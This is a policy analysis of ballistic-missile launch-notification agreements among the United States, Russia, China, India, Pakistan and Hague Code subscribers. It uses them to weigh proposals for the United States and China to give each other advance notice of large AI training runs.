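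In a January report on New START, the U.S. State Department (2025) wrote that without Russia's notifications, it had lost a principal means of learning which weapons Russia had eliminated or converted. It could no longer give details of the total size of Russia's strategic forces. Both governments evidently found it easier to withhold facts about their arsenals than warnings about their launches. A launch warning also protects the sender, since the other side might mistake a secret test for an attack.

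New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no legal limits on the two countries' strategic weapons (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). A month later the United States launched a Minuteman III. When a reporter asked Ryabkov whether Washington had announced it, he replied that the 1988 agreement "is working" (B92, *Moscow admits*, 2026). The Sarmat notice followed in May. By the end of that month Russia had suspended its dialogue with the United States on strategic stability and nuclear arms control, according to *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US* (Aris, 2026).

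The Congressional Research Service wrote in November that Russian officials had since repeated their commitment to giving notice of launches. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi announced in Shenzhen that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps for doing so (Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)).

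The evidence that both sides have kept to the agreement consists mostly of officials vouching for their own government. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, states that the United States continues to send notices of launches under the 1988 agreement and of bomber exercises under a 1989 agreement. The report has chapters on Russia's conduct under several other agreements but none on the 1988 one. It also says that some findings may appear only in secret annexes. Alberque and colleagues suggested that the next edition, due in April 2026, would give a clue to whether the agreement was still being followed after New START ended. That edition does not appear to be public yet.

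Confirmations from the receiving side are stronger evidence, because the recipient has no reason to make the sender look good. Kirby's statement in 2022 is one such confirmation, and Ryabkov's answer in March 2026 comes close to being another. Apart from a few such remarks, the evidence for the good record is the absence of complaints. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since 1988, and they take the lack of accusations as a sign that compliance has continued since New START expired.

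This inference is reasonable because US satellites would have detected an unannounced launch, and Washington, which has publicly accused Moscow of breaking New START at length, would have had little reason to keep quiet about it. But the two governments could settle smaller failures in consultations under Article IV, and outsiders would not hear of them. For example, a notice might arrive 20 hours before a launch instead of 24, or give an impact area that the warheads missed.

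## Broader launch-notice schemes: the US–Russian data centre, the Hague Code and India–Pakistan

The 1988 agreement binds two countries, covers two types of missile and requires notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. Governments have since tried three times to go further. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to share data from their early-warning systems and to announce many more kinds of launch. Two years later 93 countries adopted a voluntary code that includes launch notices, and in 2005 India and Pakistan signed an agreement that also restricts where they may test.

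### A joint warning centre in Moscow

Demand for the American–Russian schemes grew partly out of a scare in January 1995, when Russia took a Norwegian–American research rocket for a possible American attack and President Boris Yeltsin reportedly activated his nuclear briefcase (Bleek, 2001, *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal*). According to the specialist website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005), Norway had sent a notice beforehand, but it may have got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, or officials may have registered it without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than usual.

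Collina (2010) writes in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* that Washington also feared Russia's early-warning system was in such poor condition that it could cause a mistaken launch. President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to exchange warning data. American and Russian officers first tried working together at the turn of the millennium, in a temporary centre in Colorado Springs. Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed the memorandum for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center on 4 June 2000. The White House (2000) presented it as building on the experience in Colorado Springs.

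The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) provides for sharing data on launches once they are detected, rather than advance notice. American and Russian officers would work together in Moscow around the clock. When either side detected a launch, it would give the other a processed report, as close to real time as possible. The report would give the time and place of launch, the general class of missile, its compass direction, where and when it should land, and whether there was one missile or several. Neither side would have to reveal which instrument had detected the launch. A Russian officer puzzled by a radar track could ask an American colleague, whose satellites might show a single rocket flying harmlessly out to sea.

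The two governments planned to widen the exchange in three phases:

- Phase I covered ICBMs and SLBMs belonging to either country and, with rare exceptions, their space rockets.
- Phase II added their other ballistic missiles with a range of more than 1,500 kilometres or a peak altitude of more than 500.
- Phase III added other countries' ballistic missiles with a range or peak altitude above 500 kilometres, if they were heading over or into American or Russian territory. It also added any foreign launch that one side thought might confuse the other's warning system.

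### The companion system of notices

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed a second memorandum, on advance notice, in Brussels on 16 December 2000. It would have required messages before and after each launch, sent through the Moscow centre.

Accounts differ on which launches required notice. An American official who had worked on the negotiations told Bleek that notice was due if a missile's range or its peak altitude exceeded 500 kilometres. Alberque and colleagues write that both had to exceed 500 kilometres. A missile on an efficient path reaches a peak altitude of only about a quarter of its range, so the duty would begin at a range of 500 kilometres under the first version and roughly 2,000 under the second. SpaceRef's *Spacelift Washington*, written just before the signing, also gives the first version, which is probably correct.

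According to Alberque and colleagues, the sender had to give notice between 24 hours and 30 days before a four-day launch window opened. It could extend the window with an hour's warning, and a single notice could cover several launches. After each launch, it had to send a confirming report within 48 hours.

Two of these terms dealt with weaknesses in the older rules. The 30-day limit stopped a government from announcing a test so early that the recipient would have forgotten it. The post-launch report let the recipient compare its own detections with the sender's account, which would have been a useful check on a failing warning system. However, the recipient would have learned less about each launch from a notice that covered several in one window.

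The second memorandum also let governments exempt combat launches, according to Bleek's official, and withhold notice of some space launches, for instance on grounds of national security. Russia's Oreshnik strike on Dnipro in 2024 would have met the range condition, but Russia could have exempted it as a combat launch. The 1988 agreement has no exemption for combat launches.

Both governments hoped that other countries would join. A Russian factsheet in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000) gives the planned capacity as 200 users, enough for nearly every country.

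### Why the centre never opened

In September 2000 the White House (2000) expected the centre to start work in June 2001 and to be fully operational by that September. But the June 2000 memorandum had left two legal questions open, and either could delay construction. The two sides would decide which taxes and customs duties applied only after they had settled the centre's design, and they could not start building until they had agreed who would be liable for damage.

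They spent years on both questions. The United States did not want its personnel and contractors in Russia to pay Russian taxes or be liable for damages there. Admiral James Ellis also listed cost-sharing among the unresolved issues, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*, even though the memorandum had divided the costs equally. In autumn 2006, a settlement over another joint project offered a model for the centre, which was to occupy a renovated kindergarten in Moscow.

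By then missile defence had become the larger obstacle. President George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, gave it priority over the joint schemes. His administration later planned to station ten interceptors in Poland, which it said would protect against Iranian missiles. Two Russian officials said in April 2007 that the centre's fate now depended on that plan (Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*). Moscow would not want to reveal sensitive details of its early-warning system to a country that was placing interceptors nearby. American officials were surprised and thought only minor issues remained. By early 2008 Russia had released the site for another use, though it had identified two alternative sites (Arms Control Today's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices*).

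According to SpaceRef, the US Air Force, Army and Marine Corps objected to the notice requirements before the signing, and the Navy expressed strong concern. Critics feared that the rules would make it harder to launch reconnaissance satellites at short notice in a crisis. The exceptions for space launches may have been meant to meet that objection.

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised in June 2010 to keep working on exchanging launch data. The original ten-year term of the June 2000 memorandum had ended that month, and the centre still did not exist. Alberque and colleagues write that the two sides gave up after Russia violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

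Taxes and liability explain why the centre missed its opening date, but two governments that badly wanted it would have resolved those issues within ten years. Missile defence probably did more to keep the centre from opening, because it gave Russia a reason not to want the arrangement at all.

### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation took effect on 25 November 2002. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on missile exports, wrote the first draft. Their main concern was the spread of missiles, and launch notices are only one part of the Code. Subscribing states also promise restraint in developing and testing ballistic missiles, and report each year on their missile policies and the previous year's launches.

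A notice under the Code should include "such information as" the general class of missile or space rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The standard form also has a space for single or multiple launches, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2023). Subscribers don't have to give an impact area, so an officer at a warning centre could match the class and direction with a launch on the screen but would not know in advance where the missile should come down.

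The Code sets no deadline for notices and does not firmly define the missiles it covers, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) points out. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and has no inspections or penalties. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, argued in *International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002) that legal form mattered less than the will to comply, because countries also broke binding treaties.

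The Code has 145 subscribers. Qatar became the 145th in March 2024, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, and the EU consortium still counted 145 in August 2026. Alberque and colleagues give both 145 and 154, and the second figure looks like a transposition of digits. Most subscribers have no ballistic missiles or space rockets to announce. Four of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, China, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel, have not subscribed. Nor have Iran, Egypt and Syria.

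Even the two largest missile powers inside the Code were slow to follow it. Bolton said on the day the Code was launched that the United States would base its notices on the planned system with Russia, and would reserve the right to launch without notice in war. That system never started, so neither did the American notices. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped on 1 January 2008. Foreign officials told Arms Control Today that Moscow had stopped because other members rejected its proposal to make notices and annual reports more optional, and because some members, presumably above all the United States, were sending no notices. These two complaints seem somewhat inconsistent, though Russia argued that looser rules might attract countries such as China and India (India has since joined).

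In May 2010 the United States told the other subscribers to the Hague Code that it would announce its commercial and NASA space launches and the "majority" of its ICBM and SLBM launches, according to an Associated Press report in The Moscow Times. Diplomats expected Russia to resume its own announcements in return. The EU consortium writes that both countries have been meeting their obligations under the Code, but Alberque and colleagues think open sources can't show whether this is true, because the notices are confidential.

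If a government says it will announce the majority of its launches but not which ones it will leave out, an unannounced launch may be one of the exceptions. A missing notice therefore means less under the Code than under the 1988 agreement.

The Code also went almost eight years without American notices because the United States chose to wait for its system with Russia. The United States and China could repeat this mistake with AI if they agreed on notices between themselves and asked other countries to wait for the finished system. A simple form that any government could start using at once would avoid this, although it would be vague, like the Code.

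### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 1999, in Lahore, they agreed to negotiate a duty to announce ballistic missile tests, and they signed the resulting agreement in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires notice of every flight test of a "land or sea launched, surface-to-surface ballistic missile". It sets no minimum range, so it covers short-range missiles that the 1988 agreement leaves out.

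Each side must give notice at least three days before the start of a five-day launch window. If Pakistan wants to test between 10 and 14 March, it must tell India by 7 March. The foreign ministries and high commissions (embassies between Commonwealth countries) handle the exchange of notices. Both sides must keep the notices confidential.

The notice contains little information. The official form has blanks for the names of the two governments and the first and last day of the window, followed by a fixed sentence stating that the launch site, impact area and path comply with the agreement. The recipient learns when to expect a test, but not where it will start or end. It has to get the location from the public warnings to aircraft and ships, which the agreement also requires.

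The fixed sentence refers to limits that have no counterpart in the 1988 agreement:

- The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the international border and from the Line of Control, the ceasefire line that divides Kashmir.
- The planned impact area must be at least 75 kilometres from both lines.
- The missile's path must not cross either line and must stay at least 40 kilometres away from them.

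These rules restrict testing itself, so the agreement does more than a pure confidence-building measure would. Presumably they were included because India and Pakistan share a border. A ballistic missile at speed covers 40 kilometres in less than a minute, so an officer who saw one flying along the border would have no time to check for a notice.

The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power through the atmosphere, or missiles fired at aircraft or satellites. Alberque and colleagues say it covers submarine-launched missiles only when they are tested on land or from a surfaced submarine. But the text doesn't mention submarines, and "sea launched" could also include an underwater launch. Alberque and colleagues also worry that a country may fire several missiles in one window, which could hide an attack among tests.

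Senior officials in New Delhi and Islamabad told Alberque in interviews between 2022 and 2025 that both sides had complained of missing notices, including for tests of long-range and submarine-launched missiles. Pakistan also objected that India had given less than three days' notice of a test of its Agni-5 missile, according to IAS Gyan, an Indian exam-coaching website. Because the notices are confidential, outsiders can seldom tell whether a complaint concerns a real breach or a disagreement about what the agreement covers.

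On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that came down near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu. India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, and Pakistani officials said the missile was unarmed. The Deccan Herald reported that one of them thought it might be a BrahMos, a cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Alberque and colleagues identify it as a BrahMos.

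India had no duty to announce BrahMos tests, so Pakistan could infer nothing from the lack of a notice. If the agreement had covered cruise missiles, Pakistani officers could have ruled out an ordinary test. They would still have had to decide whether the launch was an accident or an attack, so a prompt call would have been more useful. The two countries had hotlines, but India did not use them to alert Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only about two days later.

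### Do modest schemes last?

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems "often fail due to a lack of shared security interests". Their conclusion is plausible, since a short notice requires little negotiation and reveals little, but it is based on very few cases.

The few launch-notice agreements include those of 1988 and 2005 and one between Russia and China, which took effect on 16 December 2010, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010). The Russian–Chinese agreement lets each country withhold some notices. The EU consortium lists it as still operating.

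The main intrusive schemes that failed are the Joint Data Exchange Center and the notice system of December 2000. They count as one case because the same governments planned them together and the notices depended on the centre. Alberque and colleagues also describe a scheme in which NATO and Russia shared radar data on aircraft through coordination centres in Warsaw and Moscow. It began operating in 2011, after an exercise that simulated the hijacking of an airliner, and ended when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

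| Scheme | Parties | Shares sensor data | Needs new facilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 agreement | United States and Russia | No | No | In use |
| Data centre and notice system, 2000 | United States and Russia | Yes | Yes | Never started |
| Hague Code, 2002 | 145 countries | No | No | In use, with gaps |
| Agreement of 2005 | India and Pakistan | No | No | In use, compliance disputed |
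| Agreement in force since 2010 | Russia and China | No | No | In use |
| Airspace scheme | NATO and Russia | Yes | Yes | Operated from 2011 to 2014 |

Both schemes that shared sensor data also needed new facilities, and both were between Russia and Western countries at a time when their relations were worsening. There are too few cases to tell which of these three conditions harmed the schemes. The United States and Russia could have sent the wider notices of 2000 through their existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Trying this would have shown whether they objected to announcing more launches or only to the Moscow centre.

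Earlier arms treaties also fit the pattern badly. SALT II's launch-notice clause was modest, yet it failed along with the treaty. START I's telemetry exchange, though far more intrusive than any launch notice, lasted 15 years.

An agreement can also last without working. The India–Pakistan agreement, which has a worse record than the 1988 agreement, renews automatically every five years unless one side objects, so it can stay in force while both governments complain about missing notices.

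A launch-notice scheme probably has a better chance if existing staff and channels can run it and neither side has to expose its warning system. AI notices could meet the first condition if Washington and Beijing staffed their new incident channel and also used it for planned activities. Avoiding similar exposure would be harder, because a useful notice of a training run would reveal something about the model itself.

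## China's Pacific missile tests of 2024 and 2026

China has no launch-notice agreement with the United States and has not subscribed to the Hague Code. When it fires a missile into the Pacific, it decides whom to tell, how early and in how much detail. It did this in 2024 and again in 2026, and the United States praised the first notice but condemned the second.

### A day's notice in 2024

On 25 September 2024 China launched an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first ICBM test there since 1980. *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China* (Maloney, 2024) reports that China gave 24 hours' notice to the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the Japanese coast guard. The United States and Russia must give each other 24 hours' notice, but China had no such obligation to any of the countries it told. A Pentagon spokesperson called the notice "a step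 in the right direction". In November the United States voluntarily notified China of a Minuteman III test. Maloney wanted the United States to keep doing this for every test, even if China did not reciprocate, but there is no public sign that it became regular practice.

Alberque and colleagues add France to the list of recipients, but French Polynesia complained that nobody had warned it. Both accounts could be true if the French government received the notice and did not pass it on. Alberque and colleagues think China was more open than usual because the launch was so rare and because it feared a hostile reaction from its neighbours. If so, the notice was a response to one unusual event, and the United States had little reason to expect similar notice next time.

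### Two hours' notice in 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a ballistic missile into the Pacific. Beijing did not name the type. A military expert quoted in the Global Times thought it was probably the JL-3, which the Pentagon believes could reach the continental United States from Chinese coastal waters, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). Taiwanese sources said the missile came down about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium reports that China had closed an area of sea and airspace around the test, and that Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed they had received notice. All three countries still expressed concern.

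Two days later the US State Department complained that the notice it received had come only a few hours before the launch and lacked detail. In August Victoria Nibarger, a department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the countries China notified had received "only two hours' notice at best", and that China had not warned every country the test might affect (ChinaTechNews, *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean*, 2026). The department has not said publicly which details were missing. It did say that the United States had monitored the test (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026).

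Two hours' notice leaves little time for a message to reach early-warning officers, and a submarine launch may come from a place they don't expect. Maloney recalls that in 1980, when the Soviet Union test-fired four missiles from submarines, the American warning system projected that one was heading for the United States. Officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat.

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied on 9 July that China had released information in a timely manner and told the United States and other relevant parties in advance, in line with international law and practice (China Daily's *China rejects US criticism over missile test notification* (2026)). In Geneva, Chinese diplomat Li Chijiang called his country's launches "safe, standardized and responsible". Neither said how many hours ahead China gave notice or what the notice contained.

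The two governments therefore disagree about how much notice a country should give, not about the facts. A message sent two hours before a launch is advance notice, and it would have satisfied the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow, which sets no minimum. No document that binds China sets one either.

Mao also accused the United States of double standards, because it launches strategic missiles from submarines every year. She has a point, since the United States has no duty to tell China about any of these launches. It announces them to Russia under the 1988 agreement and has promised Hague Code subscribers notice of most of them. The United States could easily reply that China would receive the Hague Code notices if it subscribed.

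### Forty-one states ask for 24 hours

On 11 August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries issued a joint statement in Geneva. The United States initiated it, according to Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). It calls on all countries that launch ICBMs, SLBMs or space rockets to give the affected states at least 24 hours' notice, with the same items as a notice under the Hague Code. It also calls for clear warnings to ships and aircraft, including for the areas where missiles are expected to land. The statement refers to "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" that departed from the practice of most states, but does not name China.

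All 41 signatories already subscribe to the Code, which sets no deadline, so they were asking China for something the Code does not require of them. The text they signed only calls on countries to give advance notice, though ChinaTechNews describes the signatories as committing themselves to it.

The list of signatories is also rather narrow, consisting mostly of NATO members and other American allies and partners. Russia, which has the longest record of giving notice after the United States, did not sign, and neither did India or Tonga. Indonesia supported the call without signing.

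China's ambassador dismissed the statement as "political". According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, he said that China had given some notices voluntarily and that neither this practice nor the Hague Code bound it. He was right that neither was legally binding, so China committed no breach by giving a day's notice in 2024 and, according to the United States, only two hours' notice in 2026. The United States could only express disapproval and gather others to do the same.

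Even so, Chinese officials insisted that they had given adequate notice, and did not claim that a nuclear power may launch without telling anyone. This suggests that they accept some expectation of notice. That expectation is a norm of sorts, but it's too loose for a recipient to know when a message should arrive. An American officer who sees an unannounced Chinese launch can't treat the lack of notice as a breach, but could do so if the missile were a Russian ICBM.

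### Nothing on launches at the autumn summits

The two governments could have settled the matter when Xi visited Washington in September. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, which include the AI incident channel but no arrangement on missile launches. The two sides also want to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communications "as soon as possible". It might cover launch notices, though no public account of the memorandum mentions them.

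In 2014 the two defence ministries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, but its limits are a reason for caution. Alberque and colleagues point out that it is non-binding and does not oblige either side to announce anything in particular. It only provides a framework for voluntary exchanges that the two sides would negotiate later.

The day before Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) suggested that they start talks on the United States and China notifying each other of ballistic missile tests. The leaders' joint statement did not mention such talks. Arms Control Today noted that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their arsenals. That might be an opening, but one omission is weak evidence of a new policy.

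### Why Beijing has declined

China has never published a full explanation for refusing a launch-notice agreement with the United States. Most of the reasons cited are outsiders' guesses or come from remarks about other agreements.

| Reason | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Notices would help American intelligence collect data on Chinese tests | Inference by Alberque and colleagues, though they report similar worries about secrecy from unofficial US–China talks |
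| China does not want to advertise how often it tests | Inference by Alberque and colleagues |
| Safety rules encourage American risk-taking near China | Inference by Alberque and colleagues, with some support in a Chinese white paper |
| Launch notices should be part of wider arms control, not a separate measure | Chinese officials, in unofficial talks |
| An agreement modelled on the Cold War implies hostility | China's stated objection to an incidents-at-sea agreement |
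| The Hague Code neglects developing countries, and the United Nations should handle the subject | Chinese officials, about the Code only |

Advance notice of land-based missile tests into a closed area of ocean would probably not help foreign intelligence much. A government that knows the date and place of a test can send ships and aircraft to record the missile's flight, but China already warns sailors and pilots about many of its launches, and foreign militaries read those warnings. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) argue in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* that notices would not make the three powers' existing and planned means of collecting intelligence much more effective. Submarine launches are more sensitive, but China could ask to name only a quadrant of an ocean, as the 1988 agreement allows.

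In 2021 China tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined, according to a Pentagon report that Alberque and colleagues cite. The Pentagon could evidently count them without Chinese notices, so announcing launches would not give away a secret. Beijing may well object more to supplying its critics with an official record of every launch.

According to the argument about risk-taking, American commanders may operate closer to China if they can rely on rules and hotlines to prevent a clash, and Beijing would rather they stayed away because they were unsure what would happen. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 "opposes the hypocritical approach of inciting confrontation and creating crises" while calling for lower nuclear risks. That passage is consistent with the argument, although it doesn't mention launch notices. The argument fits encounters at sea much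 better than missile tests, because notice of a launch in the South Pacific doesn't make it safer for an American destroyer to sail through the Taiwan Strait.

A simpler explanation is that Beijing has not felt much need for an agreement. China doesn't normally test its missiles eastward, and American tests in the Pacific don't threaten Chinese territory, so neither country has had the other's test missiles flying toward it. This may be changing, as China has now fired missiles into the Pacific twice in under two years and is building its own early-warning system. Acton and colleagues point out that such a system could mistake an American test for an attack, which would give Beijing a reason to want notices from Washington.

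### What China accepted from Russia

Russia had a stronger reason to seek notices because most Chinese ICBM tests fly north or northeast, toward its territory. In April 2008 Putin told President George W. Bush that Russia's foreign minister was working hard on an agreement with China, and the two countries signed one in Beijing on 13 October 2009. Maloney calls it China's first bilateral arms control agreement.

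Alberque and colleagues set out its terms. The duty applies to ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but only in certain directions. China must announce launches to the west, northwest, north and northeast, and Russia those to the east, northeast, south and southeast. The agreement also covers space rockets and has special provisions for missiles launched within an hour of each other. The other main terms are:

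- The sender must give notice between 24 hours and 30 days ahead, and the notice stays valid for 14 days.
- A missile notice gives the category of missile, the launch area, the date and time, and the expected impact area. For launches at sea, the launch area may be as vague as in the 1988 agreement.
- The sender confirms the launch within 48 hours afterwards.
- Each side could withhold advance notice of one launch during the first five years, and may now withhold two a year.
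- Both sides keep the notices confidential and meet at least once a year to discuss how the agreement is working.

In several ways this is more demanding than the 1988 agreement, which requires neither the hour of launch nor a report afterwards. China is evidently willing to tell another nuclear power when and where it will test a missile. The claim that it refuses to notify Washington because notices reveal too much is therefore incomplete, since its decision must also depend on who receives them.

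China's 2024 and 2026 tests probably didn't require notice to Russia. Both missiles flew southeast toward the South Pacific, and China has to notify Russia only of launches in certain other directions. This rule resembles the 1971 clause about launches toward the other party, but it is less vague because it names compass directions. It may be going out of date, because in 2021 China tested a weapon that can travel partway around the Earth in orbit and so could reach Russia after a launch in the opposite direction.

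It is hard to say how well the agreement works because the notices are confidential. Outsiders don't know how many the two countries have sent or how often they have used their right to withhold one. The best evidence that it works is that in 2020 they extended the original ten-year agreement until 16 December 2030, and neither has publicly accused the other of failing to give notice.

Several features probably made the agreement acceptable to Beijing. It covered only launches in certain directions, which left out many tests, and the right to withhold notices let the military hide a few sensitive ones. Because the notices were confidential, nobody else could use them to criticise China. The preamble mentions increasing trust but not nuclear war, which suits a government that objects to agreements implying hostility.

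Political relations between Russia and China had also improved a great deal by then. In 1994 the two countries had promised not to aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. A separate agreement that year let either country declare temporary danger areas at sea, including for missile tests, and required the other's ships and aircraft to avoid them. They had also settled most of their border disputes. The United States could copy the terms of the 2009 agreement, but it doesn't have this history with China. Even on good terms with Russia, China agreed only after Russia had pressed it for a long time.

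China and India have no launch-notice agreement, but that doesn't show whether good will matters more than an agreement's terms. The two countries distrust each other and also don't test missiles in each other's direction, and either fact could explain why they have no agreement.

### Proposals for an agreement with Washington

Maloney proposes a bilateral agreement under which the United States and China would each give at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, including the launch and impact locations. She sets the threshold at a range of 2,000 kilometres, as in the Chinese–Russian agreement, and would keep launch notices separate from any limits on Chinese weapons. China, however, sees launch notices as part of a wider bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for Maloney's approach in 1988, when they separated launch notices from START.

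Acton and colleagues want Russia to join as well. The agreement they propose would be a political commitment covering all space launches and tests of ballistic and boost-glide missiles that meet agreed conditions. A boost-glide missile rises on a rocket, then glides and manoeuvres through the atmosphere. No existing agreement requires notice of boost-glide tests. They also think the minimum ranges that trigger current notification duties are too long.

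Alberque and colleagues think Russia would almost certainly reject a three-way agreement, because it insists that Britain and France join any nuclear talks that go beyond two countries. They suggest that Trump and Xi commit to talks that build on the 2024 notice, and that the two militaries revive their working group on crisis communications. Britain, France and the United States could meanwhile set up their own exchange of notices and use it to pressure Russia and China.

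A lower range threshold would make an agreement between Washington and Beijing more lopsided, because China tests many missiles that fall short of intercontinental range. A rule starting at 2,000 kilometres would require far more notices from China than from the United States. A narrower first agreement might cover only ICBMs and SLBMs, or only launches into the Pacific. Beijing would then have to announce few tests, but they would include the two since 2024 that Washington has complained about or welcomed. This would disappoint analysts who want broad coverage, but it resembles what China has signed.

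### Asking China to announce AI activities

The contrast between the 2024 and 2026 notices shows why an AI agreement should not rely on goodwill. If Washington and Beijing promised only to inform each other "in advance" of certain AI activities, a message sent two hours ahead would keep the promise. The agreement would have to specify how many hours ahead notice must be given and what it must contain.

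China's quick agreement to an AI incident channel doesn't show that it would accept such a text. Like the 2014 memorandum on military activities, the channel came with no published rule on what must go through it. Beijing also cut off defence talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and halted arms control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to the island. AI notices that depended on general political dialogue could stop for the same reasons, whereas Russia kept up its launch notices even after it suspended New START.

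The 2009 agreement's confidentiality rule would be fairly easy to apply to AI, since notices could go to a few named officials who promise not to publish them. The right to withhold two notices a year would be harder to carry over. Russia's early-warning system can still detect a Chinese missile that Beijing chose not to announce, but not an unannounced AI project. If a country has only a handful of very large projects each year, two exemptions could cover the most important ones.

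China would also have stronger grounds for secrecy about AI tests than about missile tests. The United States can count Chinese missile tests without Beijing's help, and the two countries still have no agreement on giving notice of launches. Notice of an AI test would reveal more, so Chinese officials would presumably want something of similar value in return, such as notice of American projects that they can't observe either.

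## Announcing large AI training runs

A large training run seems easier to describe in a notice than the other AI activities that states might announce to each other, because its developer plans it months ahead, reserves the chips and knows roughly how many operations it will take. But few people have proposed that governments give each other advance notice of such runs, and their proposals leave out most of the terms that the 1988 launch agreement specifies.

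### Who has proposed it

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, suggests that the United States and China sign an AI version of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement. Because the original covered planned missile launches as well as accidents, he writes, the new one could include clauses "to notify the other country of major AI training runs" or of new military systems that use AI. He also likens such notices to the reports that American companies then owed their own government.

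Ruhl proposes this in one sentence of an article about hotlines. He doesn't say how large a run must be to require notice, how early the notice should come or what it should contain. He also chose the vaguest of the launch agreements as his model, so copying it would not supply these details.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than people, has published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An appendix sketches the stages by which the United States and China might reach it. At the second stage, the two countries would "pre-notify" each other of major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. No limits on AI would apply yet, so this stage resembles the 1988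 agreement more than anything in the treaty itself does. But the proposal is a single line that doesn't specify the thresholds, how far ahead notice must be given or what it must contain, and the appendix describes the whole sequence as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

Other writers on US–Chinese cooperation mostly ask for less. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by the American think tank IAPS, proposes procedures for reporting AI incidents. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites US–Soviet exchanges of data on missile systems as an instructive precedent, but it recommends sharing limited information about misuse and safety incidents. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) summarises four options: talks on military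 AI, a leaders' summit, meetings of technical experts and work with allies. None of these involves announcing a training run. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that each side could perhaps contact the other between meetings about an "extraordinary or urgent development", but that would not cover a run planned months ahead.

People who worry more about AI tend to propose controls without considering advance notice as a separate measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments approve models in advance and collect reports on how data centres are used, with an international agency monitoring the national systems. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan for countries to publicly declare their computing infrastructure and then pause all new training runs. Notice on its own may have few advocates because it reveals more than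 cautious diplomats want to ask for but wouldn't stop anything that the more worried group fears.

### Notice, approval and prohibition in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty requires advance reporting of training runs, but it also includes inspections and a ban. Which rules apply depends on the size of the run.

| Size of training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
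| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A report before the run starts, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | The run may not take place, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

The ban starts lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that already exists.

A government would send its report to a joint technical body, which would share information on declared runs with Washington and Beijing. A rival would therefore learn of each declared run, as it does of a missile launch. The report would have to include far more than a launch notice, which gives a date and two places. It would have to contain all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP.

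The draft requires this report "prior to initiation" but sets no minimum lead time, whereas it requires at least 14 days' notice for planned transfers of AI chips. The lack of a minimum matters little, because inspectors from both countries must be at the data centre and approve the run in writing before it can start, and either side can refuse. During the run, the technical body may ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour.

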